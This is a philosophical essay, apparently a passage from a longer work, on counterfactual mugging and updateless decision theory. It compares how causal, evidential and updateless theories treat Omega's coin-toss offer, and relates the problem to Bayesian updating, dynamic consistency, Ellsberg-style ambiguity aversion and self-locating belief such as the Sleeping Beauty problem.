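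But there are ordinary reasons to repay Bob. He is a friend, and you would like him to do the same again. Also, nothing in the story says that he gave you the prize only because you would have repaid him. Nesov removes these ordinary reasons by stipulating that the deal is unique and that the agent's choice will change nothing else. She can't be paying to protect her reputation, win Omega's goodwill, strengthen a useful habit or improve her prospects in a later round. If the game were repeated, and Omega based its later forecasts partly on what she did today, even someone who cared only about the future effects of her acts would have good reason to pay.

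The late announcement removes another reason to pay. Nesov points out that if the agent had known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses Omega. After tails, paying would then cost her $100 and refusing would cost her $1,000, so choosing by the posterior would lead her to pay. Schwarz says nobody disputes that in Newcomb's problem it is wise to commit to one box if you can do it before the prediction. He adds that such a commitment effectively turns your future self into an automaton that executes the plan without making a decision. Nesov wants a case in which the later self still has to decide whether to pay.

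Anybody who met such a stranger in the street would suspect fraud, but a reader who refuses for that reason hasn't answered the question, so we assume that Omega is honest. As one commenter observed, Omega might also know in advance how the coin will land, in which case we must assume that its decision to play didn't depend on that knowledge. If it approached people only when the coin was going to land tails, nobody would ever collect the $10,000 and the plan to pay would be worth −$100.

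Nesov's last stipulation concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If a quantum event settled the toss, there would be another branch in which someone almost exactly like the agent receives $10,000 because the agent is a payer. She could then pay out of concern for that person, without ignoring anything she has learned. Nesov therefore supposes that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches and that she does not care about the rest, so for her purposes the $10,000 exists only in a situation that never arose.

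The stipulations leave open how Omega makes its forecast. If it simulates the agent, she may have to consider whether she is the simulation. The stipulations also leave some doubt about whose expectation the $4,950 is. Nesov asks the agent to take up her point of view before the toss, but she knew nothing about the game then. The figure is the expectation of a hypothetical earlier self who knew the rules but not the result.

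That choice of standpoint needs a defence. One of Nesov's commenters proposed that an agent should do whatever her past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and her present preferences, but then noticed that perfect knowledge would include how the coin would land. A past self who knew that would have committed to refusing. Another commenter thought it most natural to use the information the agent actually has when Omega asks. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* objects more generally that the usual description of the gamble leaves important elements unspecified.

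### What the decision theories recommend

MacDermott and colleagues give a formula for each of the main decision theories and work out what followers of each theory do in Newcomb's problem, with a closed box and with transparent boxes. They do not discuss counterfactual mugging, but the same formulas give the results for it in the last column of this table.

| Theory | Closed box | Transparent boxes, second box full | Counterfactual mugging |
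|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | takes both | takes both | refuses |
| Evidential | takes one | takes both | refuses |
| Updateless causal | takes one | takes one | pays |
| Updateless evidential | takes one | takes one | pays |

An evidential decision theorist ranks acts by E[U given act, observation], and a causal decision theorist by E[U given do(act), observation]. The "do" marks the act as an intervention from outside, so the causal theorist doesn't treat it as evidence about its causes.

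Both formulas condition on the observation, here "tails". Omega gives her nothing in any of the remaining possibilities, so paying has an expected value of −100 and refusing 0. The evidential decision theorist may agree that her paying would be strong evidence that Omega had forecast it. Such evidence mattered in Newcomb's problem, where the forecast determined whether the closed box held a million dollars, but after tails the forecast no longer affects what she gets.

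The updateless formulas, E[U given plan] and E[U given do(plan)], do not condition on the result of the coin toss. Heads keeps its prior probability of 0.5, the plan to pay has an expected utility of 4,950, and evidential and causal decision theorists who use these formulas both pay. The decision depends on whether the calculation conditions on "tails", so the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, which dominates the literature on Newcomb's problem, makes no difference here.

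Dai's original updateless decision theory models an agent as a computer program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The program considers every situation in which something runs it on that input, or depends on what it would return, and picks the output with the best expected results across all of them. It performs no explicit Bayesian update. In Dai's treatment of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If its output is "pay", it ends with nothing on the branch where Omega asks and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 on both branches, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average.

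Dai also shows that his procedure reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning where that is appropriate. In his example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state a probability of red before each draw, with a logarithmic score rewarding accuracy. The best output for each history of draws is the proportion of red among the balls that are left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. Conditionalising gives the same probabilities because the problem is separable.

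The idea of choosing among plans predates 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces it to Gauthier (1994) and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), and notes that Meacham's later proposal is similar to Dai's. It also separates Dai's theory into two ideas, the first of which is choosing among plans. The second is that the agent should treat her choice as determining what her decision procedure returns wherever anyone runs it or reasons about it, including when a predictor forecasts her choice.

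A causal decision theorist who adopts only the first idea may still refuse to pay. If Omega based its forecast on an old scan of her, she is in the same position as the agent whose DNA the predictor read at birth. Her plan cannot affect the forecast, so planning to pay can only lose her money. The entry "pays" for updateless causal decision theory therefore assumes that Omega's forecast depends causally on the plan she is choosing, as it does in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs.

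Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed for Newcomb's problem and similar cases, is harder to classify. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he calculates expected utility from a counterfactual about the agent's actions instead of an ordinary probability update on them, which resembles causal decision theory. However, his counterfactual is about the output of the agent's decision procedure. A reliable prediction of her choice changes with that output, so a timeless decision theorist takes one box.

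In 2009 Yudkowsky had no doubt that the agent should pay in counterfactual mugging, but he admitted that he had no general theory that implied this. He argued that an agent who expected to meet many such problems would modify herself into one who pays, so no other answer is stable under reflection. But by the time Omega asks, she knows that she cannot win the prize. He wanted her to decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no formal account of how a choice made with one body of information should depend on the choice she would make with another.

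One commenter was puzzled by the admission, because timeless decision theory seemed to give the right answer already. The theory weights each outcome by how probable it would be if the agent's decision procedure returned a given act. A procedure that returns "pay" would win $10,000 after heads, so the agent can count that sum in favour of paying, even if she is certain that the coin landed tails. On this reading, updating on tails does not change her choice.

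The argument works only if heads still has some probability when she does the weighting. If she uses her posterior, heads has probability zero whatever her procedure returns, so the $10,000 gets no weight. If she uses her prior, she pays, but she is then following an updateless theory. Another participant in the discussion also concluded that timeless decision theory goes wrong on this problem because it updates. After reading Dai's proposal, Yudkowsky told him that Dai might have solved one of the open problems, with consequences that Yudkowsky found startling.

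### Earlier cases

In several older problems, the best plan also conflicts with the act that looks best later. One is the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which MacDermott and colleagues credit to Gibbard and Harper (1978). In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises functional decision theory, a theory by Yudkowsky and Soares that MacDermott and colleagues class as updateless, and calls its advice to take only one box in this problem insane.

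Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a less artificial case. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take her to town for $100, which she can withdraw when they get there. Both are entirely selfish, and the driver is extremely good at reading faces. Once she is in town, paying will bring her no further benefit. If she would then choose by her posterior probabilities, she will keep the money. The driver sees this in her face and leaves her to die.

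In both cases an agent who carries out the best plan already has the larger benefit when she gives up the smaller one. She can see the million in the box, or she is safe in town, and she would probably not be in that position if she were the sort of agent who would keep both. In counterfactual mugging, the person who pays after tails has received nothing and will receive nothing. Payers do better on average among everyone who plays Nesov's game, but among those whom Omega asks for money, the refusers are $100 richer. This makes counterfactual mugging a harder test of the view that one should carry out the best plan.

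Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) comes closer to it. Drescher discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees that the large box is empty. He argues that she should still give up the $1,000 for the sake of a reward she would have had if a random event had turned out differently. He later judged Nesov's version clearer, partly because Omega tells the agent how the coin landed, whereas in Drescher's version she has to work it out.

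Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, devised a case with the same structure. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. She can give a beggar a penny. A god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a beggar a penny that day. Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged now, and then stick to the plan. His traveller therefore gives the penny. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported the case, and a comment on Nesov's post dates Easwaran's report to 2007. If that date is right, Korff had the idea two years before Nesov published it, although the comment says that Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging.

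Korff's version lacks some of Nesov's safeguards. The traveller meets a beggar or a god every day, so a habit of generosity might earn her gold later. Korff remarked that if people could get food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. That seems right, but it explains why a general practice succeeds over many days, whereas Nesov's agent has only one day and already knows how it turned out.

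### A card game without a stranger's offer

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, devised a version that involves no offer. He prefers it because the original can feel like an attempt to trick the agent. As *Embedded Agency* describes it, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. This is the Brier score again, so he does best by stating his actual credence. Bob cannot see Alice's face from the next room, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They play only once.

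Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, she loses p², which is worse for her unless Bob is certain the card is low. If she chooses by her posterior, she therefore shows it. But Bob can predict this, so if she had drawn a high card and hidden it, he would have concluded that it was high and stated 1, and she would have lost a dollar.

Alice has four plans, and her losses in dollars, if Bob knows which one she follows, are these.

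| Plan | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always show the card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Only the first plan keeps Bob's credence at 0.5, and it halves her expected loss. Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents, which corresponds to the $100 that Omega asks for after tails. If the card is high, she loses 25 cents instead of a dollar, and this saving of 75 cents corresponds to the $10,000. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, the difference between the expected losses in the table.

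She cannot do better by hiding a low card only some of the time. If she shows a low card half the time and Bob knows it, a hidden card is twice as likely to be high as low, so he states 2/3. Her expected loss is then about 33 cents.

The game also makes some of Nesov's stipulations unnecessary. Bob needs no unusual powers, only a good understanding of Alice. Alice does not have to take a stranger's word for what would have happened if she had drawn the other card, because she can work it out from the rules and Bob's interest in stating his true credence. With a low card, she still has to give up 25 cents to protect a secret that she would have needed only with a high one.

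## Which step fails, the change of belief or the choice made from it

When an agent hears "tails" and refuses to pay Omega, she first lowers her credence in heads to zero and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility under her new credences. If refusing is a mistake, either step could be at fault, but only a fault in the change of belief would count directly against conditionalisation. Usually the distinction doesn't matter, because the two steps together carry out the best plan. The proof of this also shows where counterfactual mugging differs from the usual case.

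### When conditionalising finds the best plan

Let P be the agent's prior, let E stand for any cell of her evidence partition, and let π be a plan, so that π(E) is the act it prescribes after E. The expected utility of the plan is a sum over all states of the world. Sorting the states by what the agent would observe in them gives

EU(π) = sum over E of [sum over states w in E of P(w) × u(w, π)].

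Here the utility u(w, π) may depend on the whole plan. Now suppose that it depends only on the state and on the act the agent performs in that state. Then u(w, π(E)) can replace u(w, π), and taking out a factor of P(E) gives

EU(π) = sum over E of P(E) × [sum over w in E of P(w given E) × u(w, π(E))].

The expression in brackets is the expected utility of the act π(E) under the posterior. Each π(E) appears in only one term, so changing it doesn't affect the others. The agent can therefore find the best plan by conditionalising on each E and choosing the act with the highest expected utility under the resulting posterior. Conversely, if a plan prescribes an inferior act after some E with positive probability, replacing that act with a better one would raise the plan's expected utility, so the plan was not the best. In a separable problem, conditionalising and then maximising expected utility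 is equivalent to carrying out the best plan, and Good's theorem about free information depends on this equivalence.

The proof also assumes that the plan doesn't affect the probabilities, since it uses the same P(w) for every plan π. This assumption fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent who plans to take both boxes is very unlikely to see both full.

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* describes the exceptions with game trees. An ordinary tree has points where the player chooses and points where nature makes a random move. A player who forgets nothing can solve such a tree by working backwards from the end, updating at each point. If the payoffs from her moves simply add up, she can solve each point independently. Working backwards in this way fails when the tree also contains what AlephNeil calls telepathic robots, mechanical devices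 whose move depends on what the player would do in some situation, whether or not she has reached it yet.

Omega is a robot of this kind. The agent in counterfactual mugging acts only after tails, so the expected utility of her plan is

EU(π) = 0.5 × u(heads, π(tails)) + 0.5 × u(tails, π(tails)).

The payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails, not on what she does after heads, as the proof required. π(tails) therefore appears in both terms. Paying adds 5,000 to the heads term and takes 50 from the tails term. An agent who conditionalises on tails and then maximises considers only the tails term.

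The step that fails is replacing u(w, π) with u(w, π(E)), which concerns payoffs. The posterior P(w given E) does not depend on whether that replacement is legitimate. But when the replacement fails, the agent can no longer use that posterior to evaluate one act at a time and expect the results to add up to the best plan.

A problem can have such a cross-term without causing conflict. If Omega's prize were $50 instead of $10,000, the best plan would be to refuse, and an agent who chose by her posterior would refuse too. The conflict arises only if the cross-term is large enough to outweigh the loss on the branch where she acts.

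Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by never splitting the sum. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the later version of the theory, UDT1.1. The agent calculates

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs. In this formula E is a way that things might turn out, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives it on the supposition that she implements f. She finds the best mapping before considering any input, and when an input arrives she looks up the output that the mapping assigns to it. The calculation involves no posterior, but it doesn't follow that the agent lacks one.

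### A worthless ticket

Suppose that after Omega announces tails, but before the agent answers, a seller with no connection to Omega offers her a $1 ticket that pays $10,000 if the coin landed heads. The seller makes this offer only after tails, and Omega predicts only whether she would hand over the $100. She now has four plans, since she can pay Omega or refuse, and buy the ticket or decline it.

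| Plan after tails | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega, decline the ticket | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Pay Omega, buy the ticket | +$10,000 | −$101 | +$4,949.50 |
| Refuse Omega, decline the ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse Omega, buy the ticket | 0 | −$1 | −$0.50 |

The best plan is to pay Omega and decline the ticket, but no single credence in heads could explain both acts. Let c be her credence in heads after the announcement. Buying the ticket is then worth 10,000c − 1 to her, so she will decline it only if c is at most 0.0001. If she pays Omega because she thinks the coin may have landed heads, her expected gain, 10,000c, must exceed her expected loss, 100 × (1 − c), so c must be more than about 0.0099. With a credence that high, she would also be willing to spend $99 on a ticket that she has been told is worthless.

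The ticket shows why it is wrong to describe someone who pays as refusing to believe the coin landed tails, or as acting as if she had not heard. An agent who really stayed at 0.5, and valued tickets in the ordinary way, would pay up to $5,000 for this one. The updateless agent also uses 0.5, but she applies it to complete plans. If the coin landed heads, nobody offers her a ticket, so the plan to buy loses $1 after tails and gains nothing after heads. She therefore treats the ticket just as a person who is certain of tails would.

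This also changes what we should conclude from the dealer's last bet, in which staying at 0.5 did better than conditionalising. That comparison assumed that both dealers act on their final credences. A dealer who moves to 0.8 after a pass but still declines the bet does just as well, and she has the right credence for any other bet on the painting. Staying at 0.5 would also lead a dealer who insists on choosing by her posterior to decline, but it is a clumsy solution because it leaves her with the wrong credence for those other bets.

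*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* similarly explains that updatelessness means deciding in advance whether to let an act depend on a piece of information, and has nothing to do with being afraid to learn it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, likewise want to replace the advice to look before you leap with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. The agent who follows the best plan lets the announcement change some of her acts but not others. Before it, she would gladly have bought the ticket for $1, and afterwards she declines it, but her answer to Omega stays the same.

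One might object that credences are just dispositions to choose, so an agent whose choices fit no single credence doesn't have one. A commenter on AlephNeil's post comes close to this view, saying that probability is useful because it is half of a decision theory, and that adding utilities to it gives correct decisions. AlephNeil thinks that once the player's strategy is settled, questions about probability have definite answers, whatever her utilities or decision theory. Even someone who wants to infer credences from choices has a reason to measure them by the ticket rather than the payment. The ticket is a bet on the coin, because its payoff depends only on how the coin landed and whether she bought it. Paying Omega isn't a bet on the coin, since there is no outcome in which she hands over the $100 and gets the $10,000 in return.

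### The two requirements behind Bayesian updating

Economists and decision theorists have also worked from choice back to belief, asking which requirements on an agent's preferences among bets make her an expected-utility maximiser who conditionalises. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from such requirements. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism are central to the derivation, and both are usually formulated in terms of what happens when the agent learns that an event E has occurred.

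An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, whenever two bets have the same payoffs wherever E is false, she ranks them the same way before and after learning E.

*Consequentialism*: after learning E, the agent is indifferent between two bets that have the same payoffs wherever E is true.

Together these imply that payoffs two bets share never affect the choice between them. If two bets differ only where E is true, they have the same payoffs where E is false. By consequentialism, changing those shared payoffs in the same way for both bets doesn't affect how the agent ranks them after learning E. By dynamic consistency, she ranks them the same way before learning E, so the change doesn't affect that ranking either. This result is Savage's sure-thing principle, a main premise in his derivation of expected utility.

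If the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the evidence, dynamic consistency also requires her to conditionalise. For example, her prior puts the fair price of the dealer's refundable ticket at $0.80, so she would want it at $0.70. If her posterior after a pass is 0.6, she will want to return it. Only a posterior of 0.8 rules out such a reversal at every price. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

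Wei Dai discussed Ghirardato's result in November 2009, three months after proposing updateless decision theory, in a post called "Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?". According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai presented the axioms as necessary and sufficient for expected-utility maximisation with Bayesian updating. He then pointed out that one of them is violated by counterfactual mugging and by the problem of the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell which of two junctions she has reached. He saw this as a reason to use something other than Bayesian updating, such as his own theory.

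An agent who pays Omega must be giving up consequentialism. After tails, she prefers a plan that yields $10,000 for heads and −$100 for tails to one that yields nothing in either case. Under consequentialism, only the payoffs for tails would then matter to her, so she would also have to prefer a plan that loses $100 in either case to one that loses nothing, and no one who wants money prefers that. Meacham's rule, on which an agent acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, also gives up consequentialism.

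An agent who refuses gives up dynamic consistency in the broad sense, because she fails to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. But she does not violate the formal axiom. It compares only bets with the same payoffs wherever E is false, and paying and refusing have different payoffs for heads. Hanany and Klibanoff explain this restriction with the example of someone who divides a fixed budget between bets on several events. Once she learns which event occurred, she would rather have put all her money on it, but it would be absurd to call her inconsistent for that.

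After hearing the result, the bettor with the fixed budget can normally only wish that she had bet differently. In Omega's game the agent can, in effect, still move her stake, because refusing to pay after tails saves her $100 on tails and gives up $10,000 on heads. The formal framework assumes that once E has occurred, nothing the agent does can change her payoffs where E is false, so it can represent a predictor only by treating the whole plan as a single choice made at the root of the decision tree.

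Ghirardato's theorem shows that someone who pays cannot keep all the assumptions from which it derives Bayesian updating. It does not show that refusing is irrational, since the agent who refuses maximises expected utility and conditionalises, and so satisfies all his axioms. It shows that paying is irrational only if rationality requires consequentialism even when what one does after E affects what one would have received otherwise. Dai concluded that the agent who pays should replace updating with something else. The ticket case suggests a smaller change, in which she gives up consequentialism as a rule for choice but still revises her credences by conditionalising.

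### The same conflict without a predictor

Economists found a conflict between the same two requirements in a setting with no predictor. It affects people who are averse to *ambiguity*, who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. According to Galanis (2021), expected-utility preferences can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but preferences that are sensitive to ambiguity must violate one of them.

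Hanany and Klibanoff illustrate this with a version of a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 120 balls, of which forty are black and the other eighty are red and yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on black than on red for a prize of 1, since they know the odds of black. But if yellow also wins the prize, most would rather bet on red or yellow than on black or yellow, since they know that exactly eighty balls are red or yellow. No single probability for red explains both preferences, because the first requires red to be less likely than black and the second requires it to be more likely.

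In a standard model, such people have a set of priors instead of one, and they value each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, the probability of black is 1/3 and the probability of red may be anything from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow, and the agent then chooses between betting on black and betting on red. If the ball is not yellow and she conditionalises every prior in her set, she values the bets as follows.

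| Bet | Lowest expected payoff before the announcement | Lowest expected payoff after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black wins, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Red wins, yellow pays 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Black wins, yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 4/9 |
| Red wins, yellow pays 1 | 2/3 | 3/7 |

When yellow pays 0, she plans to bet on black and does so. When yellow pays 1, she plans to bet on red, but after the announcement she prefers black. By her earlier valuation, this switch lowers the value of her position from 2/3 to 7/12. She would therefore give up to 1/12 of the prize to avoid hearing the announcement, much as an agent who will refuse Omega has reason to avoid hearing how the coin landed.

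The conflict arises however the agent updates her set of priors. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, the two problems offer identical choices, with a prize of 1 for guessing the colour, so consequentialism requires her to choose the same colour in both. But dynamic consistency requires black when yellow would have paid 0 and red when yellow would have paid 1.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency by having the agent apply Bayes' rule to only some of her priors. Which ones she keeps depends on the problem and on what she planned. After "not yellow", she may keep priors on which black has a probability between 1/2 and 4/7 in the problem where yellow pays 0, and between 4/9 and 1/2 where yellow pays 1. She could use 1/2 in both problems, but not once Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red. To stick to her original choices, she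 then needs probabilities for black of at least 19/36 in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other, so she can't keep the same priors in both.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to other models and defends it on the ground that someone choosing an updating rule in advance would want exactly such a rule. In one example, an agent starts equally confident in two hypotheses about an urn of 90 balls. After she learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis that red is rare a weight of about 0.417. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule gives it about 0.459 if she had planned to bet on black alone, and about 0.376 if she had planned to bet on red or yellow.

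Those weights would be strange as credences about the contents of the urn, because the agent has the same evidence in both cases and nobody changed the balls according to which bet she was going to make. It seems better to treat the weights as a device for representing her choices. Hanany and Klibanoff mention an older rule, due to Machina and Schmeidler, that supports this reading. Under this rule, the agent evaluates an act after E by combining the act's payoffs where E is true with the original plan's payoffs where E is false, and then applying her original preferences to the whole. Machina and Schmeidler showed that, for agents whose beliefs a single probability can represent, following the rule amounts to updating beliefs by Bayes' rule while changing attitudes to risk in a way that depends on the unrealised payoffs. Such an agent therefore conditionalises but gives up consequentialism.

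The opposite approach is to keep consequentialism and accept that the agent will sometimes abandon her earlier plans. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) reports a result by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci about the preferences that ambiguity does not affect. If these preferences satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, the agent must update them by conditionalising every prior in her set. The conflict in Ellsberg's problem then arises only in her remaining preferences. As a compromise, *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Asano and Kojima 2018) weakens dynamic consistency in two ways and derives two known updating rules from the results.

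The parallel with counterfactual mugging is imperfect because the two branches interact for different reasons. In Ellsberg's problem the payoffs are separable, since nothing the agent would do after "not yellow" affects what she gets if the ball is yellow. The branches interact only because of how she values uncertain prospects, so she could remove the conflict by becoming an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The agent in counterfactual mugging is already an expected-utility maximiser, and her branches interact because of how Omega behaves. No change in her attitude to risk or ambiguity would remove that connection. Her conflict is therefore harder to blame on a defect in her preferences, though this leaves open which requirement she should give up.

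The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, and he regards rejecting it as a way of rejecting consequentialism. Others doubt that rationality requires dynamic consistency. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* appeals to Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is not in principle a single decision-maker. If the agent after tails owes the agent before the toss no more than she owes anyone else, she has no special reason to carry out the earlier agent's plan. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, finds it highly implausible that an agent's acts should always combine into an optimal plan. He thinks we can expect them not to when her preferences at different choice points are not aligned, or when her beliefs change in odd ways, as the absent-minded driver's do. But in counterfactual mugging,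 her beliefs change in an ordinary way and she wants money throughout.

### Updating as ceasing to care

Some advocates of updateless choice would reject the claim that her wants stay the same. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Scott Garrabrant, who says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". On this reading, updating is a change in what an agent cares about. She may know that the coin landed tails and still give weight to what would have happened if it had landed heads.

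To see why the two readings are easy to confuse, suppose that an agent evaluates an act by adding up

P(w) × k(w) × u(w, a)

over all states w, where k(w) measures how much she cares about what happens in w. Before any evidence arrives, k is 1 everywhere. When she learns E, she might set P(w) to zero in every state where E is false, or she might leave P alone and set k(w) to zero there instead. Only the product of P and k affects the sum, so she will make the same choices either way.

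According to the timeline, Dai pointed out in the postscript to a 2009 post that Ghirardato's agent would act no differently if she used joint probabilities instead of conditional ones, in which case her beliefs could weaken but never strengthen. After a pass, the dealer would have weights of 0.4 for "genuine" and 0.1 for "forged", and would not scale them up to 0.8 and 0.2. The bet that pays 10 or costs 12 would then be worth 2.8 to her instead of 5.6, and she would still accept it. Dai asked why human beliefs don't work like this. The argument from expected accuracy suggests one answer, which is that the aim of having accurate beliefs settles the scale of the weights, even though choices leave it open. If the dealer treated 0.4 as her actual credence that the painting is genuine, its expected Brier score would be 0.32, which is worse than the 0.16 for a credence of 0.8.

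On the caring reading, someone who pays Omega still cares about the heads state, and someone who refuses does not. *Another attempt to explain UDT* argues similarly that the agent should pay, because her decision affects a heads universe and a tails universe of equal weight, and she wins more overall by agreeing to pay. The caring reading also handles the ticket. With k equal to 1 for both results, the agent counts the prize after heads in favour of paying, but a ticket she buys only after tails does nothing for her in the heads state. So she pays Omega and declines the ticket, and she can be certain throughout that the coin landed tails.

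On this reading, those who pay and those who refuse may each be acting on what they care about, so neither need be making a mistake about evidence or about how to choose. The agent who refuses also becomes more like Ulysses, because her concerns change along with her information. Before the toss, she has reason to bind her later self, who will no longer care about heads.

The drawback of describing her this way is that an ordinary person who wants $10,000 wants to actually have it. When she learns that the coin landed tails, she learns that she will not get the money, but she wants it as much as before. Her concern would be easiest to understand if someone like her received the prize in another branch of reality, but Nesov stipulates that there is no such branch. She would have to care about a sum that nobody will ever have. People sometimes care about what would have happened, for instance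 about whether a friend would have helped them in an emergency that never came. But it is not obvious that someone who refuses to pay because she wants actual money has lost a concern that she had before the toss.

The accuracy arguments for conditionalising survive on either reading. Pettigrew defends counting accuracy only in the states that the evidence leaves open on the grounds that a person cares how accurate her credences actually are. Suppose that, after a pass, a dealer also cares how accurate she would have been after a fail. Her present credence in "genuine" has no effect on the credence she would have had after a fail, so this concern adds the same amount to the score of every credence she might now adopt, and she still does best at 0.8. She would have a reason to depart from 0.8 only if a predictor or some similar mechanism tied her accuracy after a fail to her credence after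 a pass.

Garrabrant's conclusion is more radical, and concerns utility more than belief. He thinks expected-utility maximisation is itself a mistake, because the arguments for it require agents to stop caring about excluded worlds. Ghirardato's theorem is an example, since it uses consequentialism to derive both expected utility and Bayesian updating. An agent who gives up consequentialism and pays Omega therefore cannot use that theorem to justify averaging $10,000 and −$100 to get $4,950, the calculation that made paying look attractive. She can still defend the calculation by applying the sure-thing principle to complete plans before she has observed anything. This is a commitment beyond carrying out her best plan, since Hanany and Klibanoff's agents also carry out their best plans, but those plans do not maximise expected utility under any single prior.

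## Whether the agent who pays may be unsure where she is

So far, the agent who hears "tails" has become certain that the coin landed tails. But if the coin lands heads, Omega has to work out what she would have done after tails, and it might do this by simulating her hearing "tails" and being asked for $100. If the simulated agent's experiences are just like the real agent's, someone who hears "tails" can't tell which of the two she is, so she can't be sure how the coin landed. She might then be able to update on everything she learns, choose by her posterior, and still pay.

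Suppose Omega runs one simulation after heads and none after tails. Someone then hears the request exactly once however the coin lands, so hearing it doesn't favour either result. She has a credence of 0.5 that she is the real agent and 0.5 that she is the simulation. If she is real, paying costs $100. If she is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. The expected gain from paying is

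0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

the same as the value of the plan before the toss. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this calculation, because the simulated agent's choice brings about Omega's forecast.

The argument assumes that she wants the real agent to have the money even if she is the simulation. If she cared only about the money of whoever is now choosing, paying would be worth −$50.

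The simulation argument also changes what the agent has learned. In Nesov's problem Omega never lies, but in the simulation its announcement is false of the real coin. An agent who could rely on the announcement would infer that she is real, and would refuse to pay. The argument works only if her evidence is the weaker proposition that she *hears* "tails". It therefore reconciles paying with conditionalisation by assuming, contrary to Nesov's stipulation, that she doesn't know how the coin landed.

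Any detail that Omega leaves out of the simulation also undermines the argument. Suppose the seller with the worthless ticket arrives. If Omega didn't simulate him, his arrival shows the agent that she is real, and she should refuse to pay. If Omega did simulate him, her credence in heads stays at 0.5, but she still declines the ticket, because the coin landed heads only if she is the simulation, and nobody will honour a ticket that a simulation bought. So she can pay Omega and decline the ticket while holding the same credence in heads, which she couldn't do when a winning ticket would pay whoever held it.

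### Sleeping Beauty

Beliefs about who, where or when one is are *self-locating*. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) presents the standard puzzle about them. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. After heads they wake her once, on Monday. After tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

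*Halfers* answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake and has learned nothing new. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. When she wakes, it could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails possibilities deserve equal credence. The researchers need the result only on Tuesday, so they could toss the coin after she has woken on Monday. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence that the toss will land heads should therefore be 1/2, so the two Monday possibilities also deserve equal credence. Each of the three possibilities therefore deserves a credence of 1/3.

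Elga points out that this change of belief is unusual. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing new about the world and the researchers have not yet given her the drug. According to Elga, her credence changes because on waking she begins to count her own position in time as relevant to how the coin lands.

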